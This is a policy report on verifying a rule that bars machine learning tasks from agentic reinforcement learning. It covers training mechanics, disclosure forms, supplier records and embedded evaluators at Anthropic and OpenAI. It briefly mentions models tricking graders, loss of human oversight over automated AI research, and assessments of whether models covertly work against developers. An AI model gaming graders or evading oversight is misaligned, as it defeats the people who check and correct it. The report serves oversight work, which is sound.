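# Verifying That a Developer's Agentic Reinforcement Learning Leaves Out Machine Learning Tasks

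## What the rule would forbid and what an outsider would have to check

Developers train the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In a later stage, agentic reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks with several steps, lets it work on them with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, scores the results, and adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. These tasks can come from almost any kind of computer work, such as repairing software or filling in spreadsheets. They can also come from machine learning, so that the model practises the work engineers do to build models.

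An exclusion rule would let a developer go on training a model to use tools and finish long jobs, but would forbid including any machine learning task in the training. The aim would be to hold back the model's skill at AI research while leaving most of its other skills alone. A developer could easily promise this, but an outsider would find the promise much harder to check, partly because of how the training works.

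### From a task to a changed model

Suppose a code repository contains a function that turns dates into weekdays, and the function gets leap years wrong. The task is a written instruction to repair the function and a way to score the repair. The environment is all the software the model can read or run while it works, including the repository and a command line. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They explain that an environment often comes as a container, a sealed package of software that runs the same way on any machine.

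The model attempts the task many times, say 64, always from the same starting point. A rollout is the full record of one attempt, including every command and error message. A grader scores each rollout. Here the grader is a program that runs the repository's tests and gives 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. For tasks without such a clear result, the grader may be a second language model that follows a marking scheme.

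Suppose two of the 64 rollouts pass. The average score is 2/64, or about 0.03. In one common family of methods, the training program compares each rollout's score with that average, so the two successes are 0.97 above it and the 62 failures are 0.03 below it. The program changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely. If all 64 had failed, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

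A real training run repeats this over a large collection of tasks. The training mix is all the environments and tasks in the run, with the share of training each received. The mix can shift during the run. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. An accurate account of the mix therefore has to be a record of what ran, not just a plan drawn up beforehand.

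If the container from the example stays the same, but the instruction asks the model to train a small image classifier to a set accuracy as quickly as possible and the grader measures the time, the exclusion rule forbids the task. The model still types commands and edits files, and the weight update works as before. Barber and Denain report that people in the trade distinguish "environment" from "task" in different ways, and that one simulated application may support hundreds of tasks. A developer that discloses only "code repositories with a command line" has therefore told an outsider almost nothing about whether it follows the rule. To be useful, an environment list, which itemises what the developer trained on, has to describe the instructions and graders.

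### Which tasks would count

A workable first definition is that a machine learning task asks the model to build, train, tune or study a machine learning model, or to improve the software that trains one. Three public benchmarks, which researchers built to measure this kind of skill, show the range:

- MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. It compares an AI agent's entries with the human results.
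- RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2024, has seven open-ended research engineering problems, and METR had human experts work on the same problems for eight hours at a time to provide a comparison.
- PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch, writing all the code itself. A detailed marking scheme splits each reproduction into small parts that a grader can score separately.

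These are tests, but a developer can train on similar tasks. Barber and Denain found AI research tasks among the environments for which the company Prime Intellect offered bounties, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A developer can also generate such tasks automatically. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that creates environments for training machine learning research agents, starting by instructing a language model to list 20 research topics.

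The rule is clear for central cases but not for borderline ones. One of the seven RE-Bench problems is to write a faster program for computing running totals on a graphics chip. Out of context this is ordinary performance programming, but engineers also do this kind of work to make training runs cheaper. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software bugs, includes bugs from scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and fixing one may take no knowledge of machine learning. Somebody has to decide whether the rule excludes such tasks, and two competent people could disagree.

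The rule would also have to specify which kinds of training it covers. Barber and Denain describe a second use for environments, in which developers collect successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The training settings listed in *ML-AutoResearch* are for supervised fine-tuning of open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. If the rule covered only reinforcement learning, a developer could use supervised fine-tuning to train on the forbidden tasks without technically breaking it.

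### The case for the rule and the main objection

The argument for an exclusion rule starts from the claim that skill at AI research is more dangerous than most other skills. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, calls it the most worrying capability. The note argues that once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress becomes extremely fast, and a system that people can easily control may be replaced by one they cannot before anyone has time to respond. A small lead over rivals could also become decisive. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) divides the danger into risks from the automation itself, as competition pushes companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, and risks from the rapid gains in capability that follow. Fist and Khan, of the Institute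 for Progress, a policy institute, similarly separate the risk that dangers such as AI-designed viruses could arrive earlier from the risk that people could lose oversight of the research that produces them.

Some evidence suggests the process has started. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, METR spent August to October 2026 inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks there was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The post also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the estimate.

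None of this shows that an exclusion rule would help. The rule works only if practice on machine learning tasks adds much to the skill beyond what ordinary programming practice gives, and only controlled experiments can measure that. Filtering pretraining data is a partial precedent. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from pretraining data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and could reduce their harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading their capabilities. But dangerous facts are easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns than a skill that consists largely of good programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities "closely intertwined with beneficial capabilities", using the example of hacking for attack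 and for defence.

The main objection is that an effective rule would deny companies in many industries an assistant that is good at machine learning, which they use and want help with. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says more generally that limiting a capability can conflict with commercial aims, and that the coding skill that helps an attacker also has great legitimate value.

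The loss would also affect safety research, much of which is machine learning. A researcher who wants to know whether a model conceals its aims often trains a model to conceal something and then tries methods of detecting it. Fist and Khan cite a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open safety problem and achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. The comparison covers only one problem and two people, but it is enough to show that a model without these skills could be a worse assistant to safety researchers.

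### The rules under discussion in late 2026

No law, treaty or published company policy appears to contain this exact rule as of early December 2026. The nearest proposal is Forethought's, which has two versions. In one, a company would need permission for any training run above a set amount of computing, and would get it only if it was trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the other, a company would not need permission, but it would be illegal to make a model above the threshold that meaningfully improved that automation. Both versions restrict what the developer aims for or produces, and neither lists tasks that the training may not contain. However, a ban on machine learning tasks would be a natural way for a company to show that it was keeping the agreement required by the first version.

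The public debate has centred on a different kind of limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes this as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. The summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the plan, adds that a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially and that there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work.

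Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to improve future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that safety and security work may still use the model during those days. Anthropic is also changing its reinforcement learning environments, but Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, says the purpose is better alignment and does not mention removing machine learning tasks.

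Checking an exclusion rule takes different evidence from checking a waiting period, because the rule limits what goes into a model's training and the waiting period limits how the company uses the model afterwards. To check the 14-day waiting period, an outsider would need a log of the jobs that ran on the new model in those two weeks, and a judgement about which of them were capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone keeps or publishes such a log, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. To check an exclusion rule, the outsider would need the history of the training run, perhaps months of it, but not a record of what the company's researchers later did with the model.

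The difference also affects the objection about safety research. A limit on use can allow machine learning work when its purpose is safety research, but a limit on training can't make that exception, because a model that never learned to run machine learning experiments well will also run them badly for safety researchers.

Other proposals limit capability directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. To check compliance with such a rule, an inspector would test the finished model and could ignore its training. This check is simpler, but a developer that had kept every machine learning task out of training could still fail it if its model had gained the restricted capability some other way.

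### Three claims in one declaration

Suppose a developer hands over an environment list with 50,000 tasks and states that none of them is a machine learning task. This statement shows compliance only if each entry accurately describes what the model practised, the developer classified each entry correctly under the rule, and the list includes everything the developer used in training.

Accuracy is the easiest to test, provided that the developer lets an assessor inspect what the entries describe. The assessor can pick an entry at random, open the environment, read the grader and compare both with the stored rollouts. If a share *p* of the entries is false and the assessor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

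Classifying a task requires judgement as well as access. An assessor may know everything about the task of computing running totals on a graphics chip and still not know whether it counts as a machine learning task. A written definition, a set of decided examples, and the content of the task would help the assessor decide. Forethought argues that a prohibition can work without an exact boundary, as the law against financial fraud does. That argument is persuasive for flagrant cases, but it helps less with a list of 50,000 items of which several hundred may lie near the boundary, because a developer and an assessor could disagree about those in good faith.

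Completeness is the hardest of the three to check because it is a claim that something is absent. An assessor could disprove it by finding a single machine learning task in the training records, but could not prove it by finding any number of permitted ones. Sampling from the list works well for checking accuracy but fails here, because an assessor can never draw a task that isn't on the list.

The assessor could sample from something larger than the list, such as the company's whole store of rollouts. If 0.1% of the rollouts came from undeclared tasks, about 3,000 random draws would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the store, like the list, might be incomplete. To check it, the assessor needs a total that the developer cannot easily understate, such as all the computation its chips performed or the whole change in the model's weights from the start of training to the end.

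Undeclared machine learning tasks could be a small item in a developer's accounts. Barber and Denain give a typical price of $200 to $2,000 per task and cite an estimate of about $2,400 for the computing each task uses in training. At that rate, a thousand undeclared tasks would use about $2.4 million of computing, or one part in 8,000 of the roughly $19 billion they give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. Machine learning tasks may well cost more than average, since the model has to train other models while attempting them, but even at ten times the cost, a thousand tasks would take up about one part in 800 of that spending.

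Purchase records might not reveal the forbidden tasks either. Barber and Denain heard that developers build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities secret and partly because they have their own expertise in fields such as AI research. The forbidden tasks are therefore among those a developer is most likely to build itself, in which case an outsider would have no supplier to ask.

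### Mistakes, evasion and wrong verdicts

A company can make a false declaration by mistake. It may buy a set of coding tasks without noticing that twenty of them involve training a model, or an automatic task generator may start producing machine learning tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update says developers can hardly be sure they have removed every harmful item from datasets as large as those used for pretraining. Task collections are far smaller, but the problem is similar when machines write the tasks and nobody reads them all. Such mistakes tend to be scattered through the records, and random checks find them at the rates given above. A rule of "no machine learning tasks" needs a procedure for correcting them, or one stray item in 50,000 would count as a violation.

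Deliberate evasion is different because the evader knows how compliance will be checked. A company that expects random checks of its task list will leave the forbidden tasks off it. If the company expects someone to search its reinforcement learning records, it can train by imitation instead, or do the work in a separate run under another name. Forethought thinks companies would have little reason to take such risks, because only a handful can afford the largest training runs, close oversight of so few is feasible, whistleblowers exist, and the penalties could include jail or a ban on further training. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a fair chance of detection. Forethought's note relies for that on regular capability tests during training and on supervisors inside the company, whose role would be close to that of the embedded evaluators some developers have begun to admit.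 A published list alone would provide very little chance of detection.

Assessors can also be wrong in two directions. One is false assurance, which means clearing a developer that broke the rule. The most likely cause is mistaking a check of accuracy for a check of completeness. The assessor finds every entry they opened in order and concludes that the developer complied, without checking whether any entries were missing.

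An assessor can easily make a false accusation against a developer that kept the rule, because evidence that looks damning can have an innocent explanation. The assessor may find machine learning environments on the company's servers, but developers also use environments to test models. A developer under an exclusion rule would have good reason to own some, since it would want to measure the skill it was trying to hold back. The model may also become markedly better at machine learning during training. Forbidden tasks could cause this, but so could transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* includes among its unanswered questions when models learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data and how much data that takes. Until researchers know more, such an improvement justifies asking to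 see the rollouts, but not finding that the developer broke the rule.

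## Written disclosures: training-data summaries and lists of environments

Outsiders can most easily get evidence from the disclosures developers already have to write. Since August 2025, European Union law has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. A similar California law took effect in January 2026, and companies that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice have agreed to keep a fuller form for regulators. These documents are all far less detailed than a list of environments, but they show how much detail developers now give and what a regulator would have to add.

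### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they fill in. The summary's main purpose is to help people exercise their legal rights, especially copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. On paper, the summary covers reinforcement learning, because it must include data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

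The form sorts training data by origin: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web pages, users, other AI models, and other sources. It has no field for environments, tasks or graders. It mentions reinforcement learning only in two examples. In the one under synthetic data, an AI model supplies the feedback, and in the one under other sources, humans generate the data. Agentic reinforcement learning fits neither example well. The synthetic-data field covers the outputs of other models, but a rollout is the output of the model being trained. The score may also come from a test program, with no human or AI judge.

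A developer would probably have to report the tasks as some kind of dataset, and the form requires little detail about datasets. If the developer bought the tasks from a supplier, it has to name the collection only if the collection is publicly known, and can otherwise describe the content in general terms. If it downloaded them from a public site, it has to name the collection only if the collection makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If the public text comes to 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), for example, that threshold is 300 billion tokens. A collection of 50,000 task instructions of 2,000 tokens each would come to 100 million tokens, or 1/3,000 of the threshold.

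Quantities are just as coarse. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer may exclude from the estimate "dynamic datasets", which could plausibly include rollouts. The Commission states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, so the share of training spent on each kind of task stays private.

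The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, has been able to check whether developers filled in the form correctly since 2 August 2026. Fines for noncompliance can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the Commission's notice, the Office will not check whether specific content went into training. That restriction makes sense for copyright, where the Office would otherwise have to look up millions of individual works. It would not suit an exclusion rule, which depends on checking whether machine learning tasks went into training.

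### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's answers show the gaps in the form. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release, never mentions reinforcement learning or environments. Under synthetic data, OpenAI names three of its earlier models as generators and adds that specialised internal and third-party models may produce examples for coding, reasoning and other purposes. Under other sources, it states that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve its models "on a wide variety of tasks", and gives professional knowledge work as an example. That statement would be true whether the training mix contained a thousand machine learning tasks or none. OpenAI also applies its answers about the types and quantities of data to all later releases of the model, so the same answers may have to cover several different training mixes.

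Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions reinforcement learning only to state that the training data includes "prompts and preference data" from it. The prompts presumably include task instructions, but Anthropic does not say what the tasks were about. The company wrote "Not applicable" in the optional box for further information on data processing.

Anthropic seems to have made the kind of choice that an exclusion rule would require, but for cyberattacks rather than machine learning. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's release by the blogger thezvi, attributes the model's relative weakness at cyberattacks partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. The official summary gives no indication that Anthropic left anything out.

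In another answer, Anthropic says it may train on data derived from its employees' use of internal model versions. Many employees of an AI company do machine learning work, so this data could teach a model to do that work without any purpose-built environment. An exclusion rule would have to cover the data as well, and the environment list would need an entry for it.

Developers also publish system cards, long reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Opus 5 has one sentence on the training that followed pretraining, which Anthropic describes as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" intended to bring the model's behaviour into line with the values in the company's published constitution. It names no environments, suppliers or graders. The card is much more specific about tests. For one biology test, Anthropic describes the data, the tools, the two-hour limit on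 tool use, the budget of one million tokens and both scoring measures, but does not publish the RNA sequences. A developer could describe a training task in the same detail without revealing its contents.

### How well developers fill in the form

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 questions for grading the EU summaries on qualities such as clarity and completeness. In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and could grade only five documents from other projects and companies. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued the count. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the average grade in August was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

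The total has since risen to 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The Lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and it gives both a D+ for usefulness.

In August, the Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form expressly requires developers to list the web domains from which they collected the most content. Developers could easily produce that list from their crawlers' logs. If they leave out something so simple when the law requires it, a regulator should expect them to be at least as reluctant to itemise their training tasks in a list of environments.

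The graders had only the published documents and no training records to compare them with, so these grades measure how well a developer answered the questions. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency on six of the form's seven sections after declaring that it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires little. Under the same kind of grading, a developer could earn an excellent grade for a false list of environments.

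Blankvoort and colleagues also recommend that developers state when a field does not apply, since a blank could mean either "none" or "not stated". This would matter a great deal for an exclusion rule, because a regulator can punish a company for falsely writing "no machine learning tasks" much more easily than for leaving the box empty.

### The code of practice and California's law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, includes a model documentation form. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter agree to fill in the form and give it to the AI Office or national regulators on request. Companies that build products on the model receive only part of it. The form covers the main stages and methods of training, the key design choices, and the amount and origin of the data, with model-generated data as a separate category. A developer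 answering honestly about methods would have to mention agentic reinforcement learning. But the form has no entries for individual environments or graders, so the developer could answer accurately without describing any tasks.

The public never sees the completed forms. Blankvoort and colleagues note that companies are expected to meet most of the AI Act's requirements through confidential documents. They add that xAI signed only the code's security chapter, so it has not promised under the code to fill in this form.

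California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it arguably covers data from reinforcement learning. Developers must give a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data and the number of data points, which can be a general range. They must also say whether they used synthetic data generation. But the law does not mention environments or graders, and it does not assign any agency to compare the summary with the company's records.

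### What an environment list would contain

To test an exclusion rule, a regulator would need a new form. Each row could describe a group of tasks that share an environment and a grader, in seven fields:

- Source: the supplier, public collection or in-house team that built the tasks, or the model that generated them. An assessor can then ask someone else to confirm the row.
- Task description: a summary of what the model has to do, with the full instructions for a few examples.
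- Tools: the programs, code libraries and chips the model can use, and whether it can reach the internet.
- Grader: what raises the score, together with the test program or marking scheme.
- Number of tasks: how many separate tasks the row covers.
- Share of rollouts: how much of the training went to these tasks, and between which dates.
- Version fingerprint: a short code computed from the files, which changes if anyone alters a single character. An assessor can use it to confirm that the environment they open is the one on the list.

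The number of tasks can be very misleading without the share of rollouts. Suppose a training mix has 50,000 tasks, of which 20, or 0.04%, are machine learning tasks. The model attempts each ordinary task 64 times and each machine learning task 3,200 times (64 attempts on each of 50 passes). Those 20 tasks then account for 64,000 of about 3.26 million rollouts, or about 2%. If each of their rollouts also uses ten times as much computing as an ordinary one, they take up about a sixth of the computing spent on rollouts. The form should therefore include the share of computing too.

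The form should also cover rollouts the developer collected for supervised fine-tuning. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to be more interested in this method, because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. A form restricted to reinforcement learning would therefore reveal least about those developers.

Software could fill in some of the fields automatically. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a trial platform that runs training jobs for developers and produces a signed inventory of each one, with fingerprints of the dataset and the finished model and a record of the software and settings. They argue that documents written by the developer are otherwise "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence". Developers could not yet use the platform for agentic reinforcement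 learning, which depends heavily on custom code, because it handles only simple prediction and classification jobs and doesn't let developers run their own code. A fingerprint also identifies a file without describing its contents, so somebody would still have to read the task to decide whether the rule forbids it.

A list written only at the end of training would also omit how the mix changed. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, criticise existing documentation for being a snapshot. They propose a running log that nobody can alter unnoticed and that links each training run to the version of the data and the approvals behind it. For an exclusion rule, the developer would add an entry whenever it introduced a group of tasks, recording who had judged them permissible and why. If an assessor later disagreed, a dated reason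 would be evidence of an honest mistake, while the lack of any approval would count against the developer.

### Eight entries and three versions of the rule

Even with every field filled in, an assessor needs to know which entries the rule forbids. A regulator could write the rule in at least three ways:

- A subject rule forbids tasks that are about building, training or studying machine learning models, or about the software that trains them.
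- A tool rule forbids tasks whose environment includes a machine learning library or a graphics chip, the type of processor on which developers train most models.
- A reward rule forbids tasks whose score rises when a machine learning model performs better or becomes cheaper to train.

These sound similar, but they give different answers for five of the eight invented entries below.

| Entry and grader | Subject rule | Tool rule | Reward rule |
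|---|---|---|---|
| Train an image classifier for a Kaggle-style contest; the score is its accuracy on hidden images | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fix a crash in a machine learning library caused by accents in file names; the score is whether the tests pass | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Speed up matrix multiplication on a graphics chip; the score is the speed | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
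| Fit a trend line to sales figures in a spreadsheet; the grader compares it with a reference answer | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use a machine learning library to predict the properties of RNA sequences; the score is the accuracy of the predictions | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Read three machine learning papers and plan a follow-up experiment; a language model marks the plan | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
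| Write a compiler for a small new programming language; the score is whether the tests pass | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Repair the payment page of an online shop; the score is whether the tests pass | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The subject rule comes closest to what most people would mean by "no machine learning tasks", but a developer can get around it by giving a machine learning task a different subject. The RNA entry resembles the biology test in the Claude Opus 5 system card, which Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. According to the card, doing well requires "engineering expressive model architectures", which is machine learning. A developer could build similar tasks around medicine, weather or shopping habits.

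The tool rule is the easiest to automate, because a program can scan a container for forbidden libraries. But it forbids the harmless bug fix and allows the experiment plan, which is much closer to AI research. The rule is also harder to apply when the model has internet access. A model that can download software can install a machine learning library, so a strict reading would forbid a large part of ordinary programming practice. Under a loose reading, the model could write a small neural network from scratch without any forbidden library.

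The reward rule matches how training works, since the score determines which behaviour is strengthened. This is also why the grader needs its own field. If the spreadsheet grader measured how well the trend line predicted hidden months, instead of comparing it with a reference answer, the reward rule would arguably forbid the task even though the instruction had not changed. But a developer could exploit this rule too, by telling the model to train a classifier and scoring only whether the script ran and produced a file in the right format. The model would get no reward for accuracy but would still practise the steps of training a model.

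The kernel and compiler entries raise a different problem. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, like the one for matrix multiplication in the table. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a kernels task and a "novel compiler" among the company's internal AI research evaluations, next to tasks in which the model trains a language model. All three rules allow the compiler entry, even though Anthropic evidently considers writing a compiler a partial measure of skill at AI research. But forbidding everything that might help with AI research would remove a lot of ordinary programming.

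A sensible compromise would be to forbid an entry if either the subject rule or the reward rule forbids it, and to use the tool rule only to flag entries for human review. That would forbid four of the eight entries and leave the kernel and the spreadsheet for a reviewer to decide. It would also forbid the harmless library fix, but a developer can easily replace that with a bug from another kind of software. The regulator would need to publish its decisions before training starts, because a developer that learns afterwards that kernel tasks were forbidden can't easily remove their effect from the model.

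### Checking the list against suppliers' records

When a developer buys its tasks, the seller also has a record of them. Barber and Denain describe a market that includes specialised startups, older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, and software companies that are natural partners for building environments around their own products. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, the top of the usual price range, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and the sellers would have contracts and delivery records for all of them.

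An assessor could ask suppliers what they delivered and compare their answers with the environment list. Suppose a supplier delivered 3,000 tasks and the developer listed 2,600. The other 400 need an explanation, but it may well be innocent. The developer may have rejected some because the model always passes them or can trick the grader, and kept others for testing. The assessor can ask to see what happened to those 400, which is a much narrower request than asking to see everything. If the list names a supplier that has no record of the sale, at least the supplier field is wrong.

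This check would be good at catching honest mistakes, because the supplier knows what it built and could point out any machine learning tasks. But the supplier usually doesn't know what the customer did with the tasks, so a sales record proves that they were delivered but not whether or how the customer used them. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to collect good examples for imitation, the founder thought that would be "pretty hard to answer".

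Suppliers sell some tasks to several developers, and can describe these without revealing much about any one customer. They sell other tasks to a single buyer, at roughly four to five times the price. Buyers who pay that much will probably insist on confidentiality, and a small supplier has good reason not to upset its largest customers. Few suppliers would volunteer their records, so a regulator would need the legal power to demand them.

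A developer determined to break the rule could avoid leaving such a record in several ways. It could buy an ordinary software environment, then add its own instruction to train a model and a matching grader. The supplier would then truthfully report the sale of a software environment. The developer could also download environments from a public collection, which involves no invoice, or build them itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been building "substantially more" of their own.

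Tasks generated by models are even harder to trace. OpenAI says it may use specialised models to generate coding examples, and a developer could generate machine learning tasks the same way, with no outside seller and hardly any staff involved. Supplier records are therefore useful only for checking the purchased tasks on the list.

### Trade secrets and confidential filing

Developers would object that a full environment list gives away their plans. A rival could use each environment's share of training to infer which products a company was preparing and which weaknesses it was trying to fix, and could copy the best tasks and graders. The objection has merit, since developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive tasks, which shows that keeping tasks from rivals has commercial value. The European Commission accepted a similar argument when it designed the EU summary, and chose to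 protect information about exactly how companies curate their data and train their models.

Publication could also make the tasks less useful for both training and testing. If the instructions and graders were on the public web, later models might be pretrained on the solutions and pass by remembering them.

The usual reply is that the developer could file the full list confidentially with a regulator, or with an assessor the regulator has approved, and publish only a short version. The public version could contain the number of tasks in broad categories, the developer's statement that it trained on no machine learning tasks, and the regulator's decisions on borderline cases. It could also include a cryptographic commitment to the full list, so that the developer could not replace the list later without detection. The code of practice's documentation form already works partly this way, since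 regulators can see information that the public cannot.

Confidential filing deals with most of the trade-secret objection, but far fewer people can then look for errors. The AI Accountability Lab could criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries only because the companies had published them. The regulator would have to check a confidential list itself, and would need staff who can read a grader and recognise a machine learning task under another name. It would also need permission to ask whether specific tasks went into training, the kind of check that the AI Office does not make under the present rules. The regulator could bring in more readers without publishing the list by showing each supplier the rows that name it and asking whether the description matches what it sold.

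## Inspection inside the company: embedded evaluators and audits

An assessor who works inside the company can open the tasks behind a confidential environment list, read the graders and look up which tasks a training run actually used. Since October 2026, AI companies have begun to let a few outside organisations work this way. None of them has announced a check of an exclusion rule, but their agreements show how much of its training records a developer will let an outsider read and how much the outsider can publish.

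### What METR can see at Anthropic

METR has the widest access so far. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

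METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was underneath. Other evaluators have weaker rights, because Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- First tier: the evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
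- Second tier: the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge.
- Third tier: the evaluator has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second tier. Only METR is in this tier.

An evaluator in the first tier who found a machine learning task in the training mix would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone.

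It is less clear whether METR can open Anthropic's training environments and reinforcement learning logs. Reuters lists neither among the exclusions. Anthropic says there is information it cannot publish for commercial reasons, such as training information, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative, which suggests that METR can see at least some of it. But METR has the same access as the risk assessment teams, so what it can see depends on what those teams can open. METR can probably read the environments and logs, but a regulator who wanted to rely on this should ask for an agreement that names both.

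The ban on inspecting model architecture shouldn't matter much, because an inspector can read a task and its grader without knowing how the model is built. It could still cause disputes if the same files contain both tasks and architecture details.

The new access improves on what METR had before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skill and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic had shared only some of that evidence with METR, through other projects.

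### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms differ widely in how much of the training each assessor can see.

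| Assessor | What it can see from training | What it will assess |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed |
| Apollo Research | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
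| Transluce | Tests of alignment after training, with supporting data on model behaviour | The quality and coverage of those tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Faults in training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms come closest to what an exclusion rule requires. An assessor who reads a sample of rollouts would recognise a task about training an image classifier. But METR will look for misaligned behaviour rather than forbidden subjects, and the first phase covers a single run, so a developer could have trained on machine learning tasks in a smaller run before or after it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

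The pilots are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

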